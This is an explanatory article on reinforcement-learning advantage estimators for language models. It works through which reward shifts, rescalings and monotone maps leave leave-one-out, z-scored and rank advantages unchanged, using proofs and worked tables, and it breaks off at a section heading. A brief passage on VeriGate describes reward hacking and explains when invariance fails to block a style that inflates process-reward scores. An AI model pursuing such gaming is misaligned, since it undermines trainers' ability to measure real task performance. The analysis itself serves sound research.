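# Which changes of reward do group-normalized, leave-one-out and rank-based advantages ignore?

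## What does it mean for an advantage to ignore a change of reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces. A language model writes a response to a prompt, something outside the model turns that response into a number, called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make responses with high rewards more likely. In some tasks the reward comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Summaries and chat replies can't be checked this way, so developers use a reward model, a network that gives a response to a prompt a single score and has usually learned to do so from human or AI comparisons of responses. When people make the comparisons, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

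Before the optimizer uses the rewards, a formula usually converts them into advantages, numbers that set how strongly each response is encouraged or discouraged. This conversion loses information. With many formulas, adding 10 to every reward for a prompt leaves the advantages unchanged, and with some, so does doubling every reward. Knowing which changes the advantages ignore is most important when the reward is learned from comparisons between responses, because those comparisons determine some features of the reward and leave others arbitrary.

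### One training step on one prompt

The model under training is the policy. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from an expression common to all policy-gradient algorithms, which for a whole response reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

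The gradient on the right is the direction in which moving the weights makes the response more likely. $\Psi$ is a single number for how good the response was. The step raises the response's probability if $\Psi$ is positive and lowers it if $\Psi$ is negative, and the size of the step scales with the size of $\Psi$. An advantage is one choice of $\Psi$ that measures a response against what the same policy tends to achieve on the same prompt.

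A language model produces its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and some algorithms estimate a separate advantage for each token. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that this is unnecessary in RLHF, where the reward model scores only complete responses. They treat the whole response as one action. Its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and all the tokens share one advantage.

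A step for one prompt then goes as follows:

1. The policy samples $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to the prompt. These are the group.
2. The reward model, or a checker, gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. An advantage estimator turns the $G$ rewards into $G$ advantages $A_1, \dots, A_G$.
4. The optimizer moves the weights along $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$.

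In practice, a batch holds many prompts, and the update averages over them. For instance, the loss in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) is an average over every prompt in the batch and every response in each group, with the advantages held constant during differentiation. In this plain form of the step, rewards affect the weights only through the advantages, so a change of reward that leaves every advantage the same doesn't change the update.

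### Three estimators and five rewards

Ahmadian and colleagues took up the leave-one-out estimator, which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019, for RLHF. It subtracts from each reward the average of the others in the group:

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j .$$

The rewards of the other responses estimate the reward the policy usually gets on this prompt, so no separate network has to learn it.

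The z-scored estimator comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. With $\bar r$ for the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ for their standard deviation,

$$A_i^{z} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

If all the rewards in a group are equal, $s$ is zero and the fraction is undefined. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, set the advantages to zero in that case.

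A rank advantage depends only on the order of the rewards. The version used here is that of Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, whose algorithm keeps the rest of GRPO and replaces the z-score. Let $\rho_i$ be the rank of response $i$, with 1 for the highest reward:

$$A_i^{\text{rank}} = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}.$$

The best response always gets 2 and the worst always gets −2, and the others sit at equal distances in between.

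Choi and colleagues illustrate the difference between the last two estimators with five invented rewards. The leave-one-out values follow from the formula.

| Response | Reward | Leave-one-out | Z-scored | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.375 | −0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.75 | −0.92 | −2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.25 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.625 | −0.33 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.26 | 0 |

(The z-scores use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ and comes to 1.52 here. Vojnovic and Yun divide by $G$, which would make every z-score about 12% larger.)

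The first response's reward of 0.1 is the second highest of the five. The other four rewards average 0.475, almost entirely because one of them is 3.0, so the first response's leave-one-out advantage is 0.1 − 0.475 = −0.375, and its z-score is also negative. Training with either of these estimators makes the response less likely, while training with the rank estimator makes it more likely, because its reward is higher than three of the other four. Which update is better depends on whether the size of the gap between 3.0 and 0.1 is meaningful, and we can't determine that from the five rewards alone.

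### Shifts, affine maps and increasing maps

A change of reward is a function $f$ that replaces each reward $r_i$ in a group by $f(r_i)$. Three families of such functions matter.

A shift, $f(r) = r + c$, adds the same constant $c$ to every reward in the group. A shift by 10 turns the example rewards into 10.1, 9.0, 13.0, 9.9 and 10.0. The differences between the rewards stay the same.

A positive affine map has the form $f(r) = ar + b$ with $a > 0$. It multiplies every gap between rewards by $a$, so the ratio of one gap to another stays the same. Shifts are the special case $a = 1$, and doubling is a positive affine map that is not a shift.

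A strictly increasing map, or monotone map, is any change $f$ of reward for which $r_i > r_j$ implies $f(r_i) > f(r_j)$ and equal rewards stay equal. Every positive affine map is strictly increasing, because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number and adding a constant preserves it. But some strictly increasing maps are not affine, such as the function that leaves every reward up to 0.1 unchanged and divides the excess of any higher reward over 0.1 by 29. This function changes the 3.0 of the example to 0.2 and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The order stays the same, but the third response's lead over the first shrinks from 2.9 to 0.1.

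This last map preserves the order of the rewards but lowers the group mean from 0.4 to −0.16, so the first response's reward of 0.1 is now above average. The response's leave-one-out advantage rises from −0.375 to 0.325 and its z-score from −0.20 to 0.54, which reverses the direction of both updates. Its rank advantage stays at 1, so that update doesn't change.

### Exact equality, and two properties that fall short of it

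The invariance class of an estimator is the set of reward changes that leave its advantages exactly as they were. In symbols, $f$ belongs to the class if

$$A_i\big(f(r_1), \dots, f(r_G)\big) = A_i(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

for every response $i$ and for every group of rewards the policy might produce. Vojnovic and Yun use the word in this sense when they remark that GRPO's advantages are invariant under shift and scale transformations of the rewards.

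The condition "for every group" rules out changes that preserve the advantages only on particular groups. For example, cubing leaves the rewards −1, 0 and 1 unchanged, so any estimator returns the same advantages for that group before and after. But in the running example, cubing turns 3.0 into 27 and changes the z-scores, so it is outside the z-scored estimator's invariance class. An estimator with a larger class uses less of the reward, which is desirable only if the discarded part was noise or convention.

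Exact invariance is easy to confuse with invariance in expectation. Suppose an algorithm uses no baseline and weights each response by its raw reward. A shift by 10 changes the weights from 0.1, −1.0, 3.0, −0.1 and 0.0 to 10.1, 9.0, 13.0, 9.9 and 10.0. The original step pushed the worst response down, and the new one pushes it up. Yet the average step over all the groups that the policy could sample has not changed. The shift adds $c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each response, and the expected value of that term is zero:

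$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

Lambert uses this identity to explain why subtracting a baseline can reduce the noise in the update without changing its expected direction. Ahmadian and colleagues rely on it for leave-one-out advantages, which have the same expected gradient as raw rewards. But each optimizer step uses a single batch, and on a given batch, adding a constant to every reward changes the raw-reward step but not the leave-one-out step.

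A change of reward can also multiply all the advantages in a group by the same factor. Doubling the rewards in the example doubles all five leave-one-out advantages. The update from that prompt alone keeps its direction and doubles in length. If the factor is the same for every prompt in the batch, this amounts to a different learning rate. Lambert notes that such a constant factor normally does not matter, because implementations often normalize the advantages anyway.

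No learning rate can undo a factor that varies between prompts. Prompts with a larger factor count for more in the batch, which changes the direction of the total update. In the table, each leave-one-out value is about 1.9 times the z-score beside it, and that factor is the group's standard deviation times 5/4. A group with a smaller spread would have a smaller factor. The two estimators therefore give updates in the same direction on any single prompt but weight prompts differently. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the group's standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update. They conclude that the choice of whether to divide by it determines which prompts the model learns from and how strongly. This is the reason to define invariance by equality. Defining it as "the same up to a factor"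 would put leave-one-out and z-scored advantages in one class and hide a difference that affects training.

### One map for all prompts, or one for each

A common map applies the same function to rewards for every prompt, while a per-prompt map can use a different function for each prompt. For example, a per-prompt map might add 5 to all rewards for a request to summarize an article and subtract 2 from all rewards for a request to write a poem. A common map is the special case where these functions are all the same, so an estimator that ignores all per-prompt shifts has a stronger property than one that ignores only common shifts.

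For each of the three estimators in the table, the invariance class is the same whether one map applies to all prompts or each prompt has its own. This is because each estimator computes a response's advantage only from its own group, and the same map applies to every reward in that group. The distinction does matter for an older version of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, described by Ahmadian and colleagues. It subtracts the average of all rewards seen so far in training. If every reward from the first step on is 10 higher, that average is also 10 higher, and the advantages don't change. But if only the rewards for the poem prompt are 10 higher, the average hardly moves, so the advantage of every poem, good or bad, rises by almost 10.

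### The usual source of learned rewards

Per-prompt shifts would be a curiosity if reward models had a fixed zero. Most do not, because of the way they learn. Their training data consist of pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one, and the standard way to get from such pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ at

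$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the pairs. Lambert calls this the most common kind of reward model and points out that only differences in scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability.

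If the five example rewards came from such a model, the third response would beat the first in about 95% of comparisons, since σ(2.9) ≈ 0.95, and the first would beat the fifth in only about 52%. The rank estimator places the third, first and fifth responses at 2, 1 and 0, so both gaps are one step.

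## Which changes does a leave-one-out or mean-centred advantage ignore?

Leave-one-out advantages and mean-centred advantages, $r_i - \bar r$, depend only on the differences between rewards for one prompt, as do the preferences in a Bradley-Terry model. Mean-centred advantages are z-scored advantages without the division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that Lambert describes, uses them.

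### Two formulas for nearly the same number

The leave-one-out baseline averages the other $G-1$ rewards, while the group mean also includes the response's own reward. Since all the rewards sum to $G\bar r$, the others sum to $G\bar r - r_i$, and

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} = r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

In the running example the mean is 0.4, so the first response has a mean-centred advantage of 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Multiplying by 5/4 gives the −0.375 in the table.

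*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) contains the same derivation and adds that the learning rate can absorb the factor. This works when every prompt has the same number of responses. The factor is 2 for a group of two and about 1.14 for a group of eight, so the two formulas weight prompts differently in a batch with mixed group sizes.

*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that, on average, the leave-one-out update equals the true gradient of expected reward, and the mean-centred update equals that gradient times the same factor, $(G-1)/G$. A response's own reward has weight $1/G$ in the group mean, so subtracting the mean cancels that fraction of the reward.

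### The advantage as an average of differences

Subtracting an average of $G-1$ rewards from $r_i$ is the same as subtracting each of them from $r_i$ and averaging the results:

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i - r_j).$$

For the first response, the four differences are 1.1, −2.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Three are positive, but the average of all four is −0.375 because the negative difference is so large.

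Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, carry this form over from the single advantage to the whole update. Write $s_i$ for the log-probability gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. When the differences replace the advantages in the update, each pair of responses appears twice, once as $(r_i - r_j)s_i$ and once as $(r_j - r_i)s_j$. Adding the two gives $(r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j)$, so

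$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i^{\text{LOO}} s_i = \binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j).$$

Statisticians call an average like this, over all pairs in a sample, a second-order U-statistic. Each pair pushes the policy toward the response with the higher reward and away from the other, in proportion to the difference between their rewards. The formula uses only these differences, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the result.

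### Why the class contains shifts and nothing else

If every reward in a group rises by $c$, each difference becomes $(r_i + c) - (r_j + c) = r_i - r_j$, so no advantage changes. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt because each prompt has its own group. A positive affine map $ar + b$ turns each difference into $a(r_i - r_j)$. The $b$ cancels, but every advantage in the group is multiplied by $a$, so the map is in the invariance class only if $a = 1$.

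It remains to show that no other change of reward leaves the advantages alone. Subtracting one advantage from another in the same group removes the group mean:

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} - A_j^{\text{LOO}} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - r_j).$$

The advantages therefore determine every difference between rewards. If a map $f$ preserves the advantages, it must preserve the differences too, so $f(r_i) - f(r_j) = r_i - r_j$. Rearranged, this reads

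$$f(r_i) - r_i = f(r_j) - r_j ,$$

which means that $f$ adds the same amount to any two rewards that can occur in one group. The policy samples its responses independently, so any two rewards that it can produce for a prompt can occur together. The amount is then a single constant $c$ for that prompt, and $f(r) = r + c$. The same proof works for mean-centred advantages, without the factor in front.

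The argument also covers changes that depend on the response, such as a bonus for politeness. Unless every response to the prompt gets the same bonus, the difference between some pair of rewards changes, and so does at least one advantage.

A constant counts as a shift only if it is added once per response. If a developer adds 0.01 to the reward at every token, a response of 500 tokens gains 5 and one of 100 tokens gains 1, so the change favours long responses. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026), which deals with control tasks, similarly warns that where an episode can really end, a shift of the reward changes which policy is best, and an algorithm shouldn't be invariant to it.

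### No baseline, or one that depends only on the prompt

An update that uses raw rewards is invariant to shifts only on average, because the expected value of $s_i$ is zero. On a particular group, a shift by $c$ adds

$$\frac{c}{G}\sum_i s_i$$

to the step. This extra term averages out over many groups, but its mean squared length is $c^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2/G$. A shift of 10 therefore adds a hundred times as much of this noise, measured by squared length, as a shift of 1.

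For the same reason, any baseline that depends on the prompt and not on the sampled response does not change the expected update. The usual choice is the value function, which is the current policy's average reward on the prompt. Zhou and colleagues compare zero, the leave-one-out mean and the true value function (which is unknown in practice) as baselines, with equal numbers of samples. For bounded rewards and a single prompt, the mean squared error of the leave-one-out gradient equals the error with the true value function, which shrinks like $1/G$, plus a remainder that shrinks like $1/G^2$. They also show that if the squared length of $s_i$ is uncorrelated with the reward, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better for large groups.

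A group of sampled responses can replace the value function while adding little noise. Using the group also makes the advantages invariant to a constant added to every reward, because the sampled baseline moves by exactly the same amount in the same step.

### One mean for the whole batch

Some recipes normalize across prompts. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), for example, uses the mean and standard deviation of the entire batch, so every sample above the batch average gets a positive advantage. If we only subtract the mean, all groups have the same size, and the rewards for each prompt $p$ shift by $\delta_p$, then the batch mean shifts by $\bar\delta$, the average of $\delta_p$ over prompts. Every advantage for prompt $p$ therefore changes by $\delta_p - \bar\delta$, so the advantages all stay the same only if every prompt has the same shift.

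Suppose a batch has two prompts, one for a summary and one for a poem, and both groups have the five rewards of the running example. Adding 5 to the summaries' rewards and subtracting 2 from the poems' raises the batch mean by 1.5, so the summaries' advantages rise by 3.5 and the poems' fall by 3.5. The worst summary goes from −1.4 to 2.1, and the best poem goes from 2.6 to −0.9. The step now encourages every sampled summary and discourages every sampled poem, although the reward differences within each group haven't changed.

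Dividing by the batch's standard deviation adds a second distortion. In this example, the shifts raise the population standard deviation from 1.36 to 3.75, so the gaps between the advantages of responses to the same prompt shrink to just over a third of their previous size.

This need not be a problem when rewards come from a verifier, as in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, because a wrong answer means the same thing for every prompt. For rewards learned from comparisons, however, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, advise against comparing the scores of responses to different prompts at all, because adding a suitable constant to each prompt's scores can reverse any such comparison without affecting the fit to the preference data.

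### A learned value function

Before group-based estimators became common, RLHF usually used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value function, and computes advantages from the critic's predictions. In the simplest case, the advantage is $r(y \mid x) - V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the critic's predicted reward for prompt $x$.

Wu and colleagues asked whether PPO respects the arbitrariness of a learned reward. They call two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ equivalent if there is a function $\delta$ of the prompt alone such that

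$$r(y \mid x) - r'(y \mid x) = \delta(x)$$

for every prompt and response. Equivalent rewards thus differ by a per-prompt shift, and they have identical Bradley-Terry losses. Wu and colleagues then call an algorithm invariant if, for a fixed set of prompts and responses, equivalent rewards always lead to identical updates of the policy. Their theorem states that PPO is not invariant, given the same initialization of $V$.

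For the proof, suppose two training runs start from the same $V$, one with reward $r$ and the other with $r + \delta$. On the first batch, the second run's advantage is $r + \delta(x) - V(x)$, which still contains all of $\delta(x)$. In the running example, the first response has an advantage of −0.3 when the critic predicts 0.4. With the same critic, adding 10 to every reward raises that advantage to 9.7 and makes all five responses' advantages positive.

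PPO normally computes an advantage for each token, usually with Generalized Advantage Estimation. This method multiplies the final reward by a factor $\lambda\gamma$, at most 1, for each token of distance from the end of the response. Adding the arbitrary constant $\delta(x)$ to the reward therefore changes a token's advantage by $\delta(x)$ times a power of $\lambda\gamma$. If the factor is below 1, the change is larger for tokens near the end of the response than for those at the beginning.

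The theorem depends on the critic not having fully adapted to the shifted rewards. Wu and colleagues' derivation shows that the two advantages agree exactly when the two critics' predictions differ by $\delta(x)$. A critic trained on the shifted rewards moves toward that difference, and once it has fully adapted, the two advantages agree. Similarly, *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* states that in control tasks, the difference between the estimated action value and the estimated state value doesn't change if both absorb the same shift.

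A critic may need many visits to a prompt to adapt to a constant added to that prompt's rewards. Suppose the critic stores one number per prompt and moves it a tenth of the way to the observed reward at each visit. If runs with and without an added constant of 10 saw the same responses, their advantages would still differ by 3.5 after ten visits to the prompt and by 0.1 after 44. Few RLHF runs visit a prompt that often. A neural critic can generalize across prompts, but only to the extent that the constants follow a pattern it can learn from the prompts' text. If the constants are arbitrary, the critic can't predict the one added to a new prompt's rewards.

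The phrase "given the same initialization" also matters. If the second run's critic started from $V(x) + \delta(x)$, its first advantages would equal the first run's. The two critics would then make the same errors and receive the same corrections, so in this one-number-per-prompt setting the advantages would keep matching. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a result of this kind for algorithms that learn a value for each action. In potential-based shaping, a designer adds rewards computed from a function of the state. A learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts from suitably changed values. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) restates the equivalence but describes its conditions, such as the same sequence of samples, as unrealistically strict. For PPO, a shift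 common to all prompts is easy to build into the critic's starting point by adding the constant to its output, but a different constant for every prompt would have to be known in advance.

Wu and colleagues' alternative, P3O, has no critic. It samples two responses per prompt and uses only $r_1 - r_2$, so it is invariant by construction. At the first update after sampling, before its clipping and probability ratios have any effect, the gradient for a pair is

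$$\tfrac12\,(r_1 - r_2)\,\nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)} = \tfrac12\,(r_1 - r_2)(s_1 - s_2),$$

which is the term that Zhou and colleagues' formula averages over all pairs in a group. Wu and colleagues left open how to extend their method to more than two responses. Leave-one-out advantages are one way to do it, at least for this unclipped gradient.

### What else cancels: rewards that the group shares

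The leave-one-out formula removes any constant added to every reward in a group. If the constant depends only on the prompt, nothing is lost, because it doesn't affect the expected gradient. But some developers reward a response partly for how it relates to the rest of the group, for example to keep a model's answers diverse. The part of such a reward that the whole group shares also cancels, even though it depends on what the policy wrote.

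In the simplest case, all five responses in a group get a bonus of 1 if at least two of them take different approaches to the problem. A more varied policy earns the bonus more often, so the true gradient of expected reward favours variety. But all responses in a group get the same bonus, so it cancels out of the leave-one-out advantage. Averaging over more groups doesn't help, because the bonus contributes zero in each.

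Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, calculate how much of a bonus remains in less extreme cases. Their "GRPO" is the mean-centred version, so the results also hold for leave-one-out advantages. They split a response's effect into its own expected reward and the expected total reward of the other responses in its group, given that response. The true gradient of the group's average reward adds the two effects with equal weight. An update without a baseline counts only the first. The leave-one-out update subtracts a baseline made up of the other responses' rewards, so it counts the second effect with weight $-1/(G-1)$, and a response that raises the others' rewards lowers its own advantage.

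A pairwise diversity bonus rewards each response with its average distance to the other responses in its group, under some symmetric distance measure. Let $\Phi(y)$ be the expected distance between response $y$ and a fresh sample from the policy.

1. Response $y$ can expect a bonus of $\Phi(y)$ for itself.
2. It also enters the bonus of each of its $G-1$ groupmates with weight $1/(G-1)$, which adds up to another $\Phi(y)$.
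3. The true gradient therefore gives $\Phi$ a weight of 2.
4. The leave-one-out update gives it $1 - \frac{1}{G-1} = \frac{G-2}{G-1}$.

The fraction of the bonus that survives is the ratio of the two weights,

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)},$$

or 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. However large the group, it stays below one half. The pairwise form of the advantage explains the zero. The distance between responses $i$ and $j$ contributes equally to both their rewards and drops out of $r_i - r_j$, leaving only their distances to other responses. In a group of two there are no others.

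Multiplying the quality score by a diversity term doesn't avoid this. Suppose each of two responses earns a reward of $q(1 + \lambda d)$, where $q$ is its quality, $d$ is the distance between the two responses, and $\lambda$ is the weight on diversity. The first response's leave-one-out advantage is $(q_1 - q_2)(1 + \lambda d)$. Two good answers of equal quality therefore get zero advantage, whether they are different or identical. Raising $\lambda$ only strengthens the preference for the higher-quality response, and this effect grows with $d$.

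Gao and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3.5-9B. The model chose among four options with qualities 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each answer earned a bonus for differing from the other answers in its group. With groups of two, mean-centred training put all the probability on the best option whether the weight on the bonus was 0, 1 or 5. In a second experiment, the model answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, with a reward designed to reproduce that country's distribution of answers. In groups of two, the penalty for agreeing with the other answer cancels, and the rest of the reward favours the most popular answer. The squared error against the real distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 with groups of two. With groups of four or eight it ended at 0.18, hardly better than before training.

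A larger coefficient can restore the true gradient of a purely symmetric bonus if the group has more than two members. The multiplier is the inverse of the surviving fraction, which is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. Gao and colleagues prove that for quality multiplied by distance, in general no coefficient restores the true gradient at any group size. In their exact calculations with graded quality and continuous distances, the best coefficient they tried reached 11% of the optimal objective for groups of two, 89% for groups of four and 96% for groups of eight.

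Their own estimator, Team-GRPO, credits a response with its effect on the group's average reward. Let $R$ be the total reward of the group and $R_{-i}$ the total recomputed as if response $i$ had never been sampled. For groups of three or more the advantage is

$$A_i^{\text{team}} = R - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R_{-i}.$$

In the survey experiment, this reduced the error to about 0.08 at each group size. Shifting every reward for a prompt by $c$ adds $Gc$ to both terms, so the shift still cancels. When each reward depends only on its own response, the formula reduces to the leave-one-out advantage, so a method can ignore per-prompt shifts and still use group-level bonuses. In groups of two, removing one response leaves the other with nothing to be compared to, so its distance can't be measured. Gao and colleagues replace the missing value partly with averages from other prompts in the batch, so a shift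 confined to one prompt only partly cancels.

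## Which changes does a z-scored advantage ignore?

Replacing the reward $r$ with $ar + b$, where $a > 0$, multiplies every leave-one-out advantage in a group by $a$. It also multiplies the group's standard deviation by $a$, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. Z-scored advantages therefore ignore positive rescalings as well as shifts. When groups have at least three responses and rewards can take at least three values, these are the only changes they ignore.

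### Why the slope and the intercept cancel

Vojnovic and Yun write the z-score using only differences between rewards:

$$A_i^{z} = \frac{\frac1G\sum_{j}(r_i - r_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2G^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}(r_j - r_k)^2}} .$$

If every reward $r_i$ becomes $ar_i + b$ with $a > 0$, the constant $b$ cancels in each reward's difference from the group mean, and the difference is multiplied by $a$. The standard deviation is multiplied by $\sqrt{a^2} = a$, so the z-score doesn't change. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages stay at zero. (With a negative $a$, the standard deviation would be multiplied by $|a|$ and every advantage would change sign.) Using $G-1$ instead of $G$ in the standard deviation multiplies all z-scores by the same constant, so the result holds for both conventions.

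Z-scoring treats each group separately, so each prompt can have its own $a$ and $b$. Tripling the rewards for hard prompts therefore doesn't make them count for more, because z-scoring removes the factor. To give those prompts more weight, a developer has to multiply their advantages by the weight after normalization.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) presents the invariance as protection against one kind of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. The method trains models on mathematics problems. When every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, it falls back on a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. For each step, the method adds the step's own score to all later scores in that response, then z-scores these sums across all steps of all responses to the prompt. If the policy finds a style that shifts or rescales all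 the sums in the same way, the advantages don't change.

That protection doesn't hold while a policy is still picking up a style, because some responses in a group have the style and others don't. The style then changes the sums unequally, and the responses that have it can gain. The invariance also doesn't cover a style that adds the same amount to every step's score, because the sum for a step with ten steps after it rises eleven times as much as the sum for a final step.

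### Why nothing else cancels in groups of three or more

Suppose that $G \ge 3$ and that a map $f$ leaves the z-scores unchanged in every group that the policy can produce for a prompt. Subtracting one z-score from another removes the mean:

$$A_i^z - A_j^z = \frac{r_i - r_j}{s} .$$

Let $s'$ be the group's standard deviation after the change. If the rewards in the group were not all equal, some advantages were nonzero and still are, so $s'$ is positive. Equal z-scores before and after then give

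$$f(r_i) - f(r_j) = \frac{s'}{s}\,(r_i - r_j).$$

Within one group, $f$ therefore multiplies every difference by the same positive number and preserves the ratio of any two differences. In the running example, the third response leads the first by 2.9 and the first leads the fifth by 0.1, so a map that preserves the z-scores must keep the ratio of these differences at 29.

The factor $s'/s$ could still vary from group to group. To rule this out, choose two unequal rewards $u$ and $v$ that the policy can produce for this prompt, and let $w$ be any other reward that it can produce. The policy samples its responses independently, so some group contains $u$, $v$ and $w$, with copies of $u$ in any remaining places. On that group $f$ is a straight line, and its values at $u$ and $v$ determine the line:

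$$a = \frac{f(v) - f(u)}{v - u}, \qquad b = f(u) - au .$$

Neither number depends on $w$, so the argument gives the same line for every possible $w$. Therefore $f(r) = ar + b$, with $a > 0$, for all rewards on this prompt.

As with leave-one-out advantages, the proof also covers changes that depend on the response, if $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the rewards of three particular responses.

### Changing one reward without changing the order

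Clipping rewards at 1.0 lowers the top reward in the running example from 3.0 to 1.0 and leaves the other four unchanged, so the order stays the same. The group mean falls from 0.4 to 0, and the first response's z-score moves from −0.20 to +0.14. The update for that response changes direction, as it did when the top reward fell to 0.2 in an earlier example. The table also shows the effect of raising the top reward to 30.

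| Response | Reward | Z-score, top reward 1.0 | Z-score, top reward 3.0 | Z-score, top reward 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.41 | −0.92 | −0.50 |
| 3 | top | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.79 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.14 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.43 |

The first response's advantage changes sign when the top reward passes 1.5, because the group mean is then exactly 0.1.

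Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, work out the general case. Adding $\Delta$ to the reward of response $j$ moves the mean by $\Delta/G$ and changes the variance (with division by $G$) by

$$\frac{\Delta}{G}\left[\,2(r_j - \bar r) + \Delta\left(1 - \frac1G\right)\right] .$$

As $\Delta$ grows, the z-score of response $j$ approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, and those of the others approach $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$. One extreme reward therefore can't produce an extreme advantage, but it can erase the differences between the other responses. With a top reward of 30, the second-best and the worst response in the example have almost the same advantage. With leave-one-out advantages, the differences between the other four responses stay at 5/4 of their reward differences, but the top response's advantage grows without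 limit.

Replacing the mean with a more robust centre, such as the median, doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues prove that if one common scale divides the distances from such a centre, either the outlier's advantage grows without limit or the other advantages shrink to zero. Their own estimator first passes each distance $u$ from a robust centre through the function $u/\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}$, which never exceeds $\kappa$ in size. The centre moves with any shift, so shifts still cancel. But $\kappa$ is a fixed number of reward units, so the estimator is not invariant to scale, and doubling every reward changes the advantages.

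### Groups of two keep only the sign

In a group of two, the mean lies halfway between the rewards. Each reward is half the gap away from it, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. As Vojnovic and Yun point out, the higher reward therefore has an advantage of 1 and the lower one −1, however large the gap is. (With the sample standard deviation, the values are 0.71 and −0.71.)

The invariance class is larger when each group has only two rewards. The advantages then depend only on which reward is higher and whether the two are equal, so any strictly increasing map preserves them. A map that reversed the order of two different rewards or made them equal would change the advantages, so the class contains exactly the strictly increasing maps. The proof for larger groups does not apply because it uses a third reward.

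In the running example, a group of the third and first responses produces the same two advantages as a group of the first and fifth, although its reward gap is 29 times as large. Leave-one-out advantages in a group of two equal $r_1 - r_2$ and $r_2 - r_1$, so they would keep the factor of 29.

Vojnovic and Yun show that, averaged over many groups, z-scored training on pairs therefore maximizes the probability that a response scores higher than one from the previous policy, minus the probability that it scores lower. Up to constants, this is the same reward term as in Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on preferences between pairs of responses instead of individual scores.

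When chance affects the reward, a response with a higher average reward can still lose most of the time. Suppose one response earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while another always earns 0.5. The risky response has twice the expected reward. When the two form a group, its leave-one-out advantage averages 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Its z-scored advantage is +1 when it wins and −1 when it loses, so it averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The two updates therefore point in opposite directions on average, although they agree in any single group. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models trained to predict the probabilities of random outcomes became extremely overconfident under GRPO, but not under leave-one-out or GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

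### Rewards with only two values

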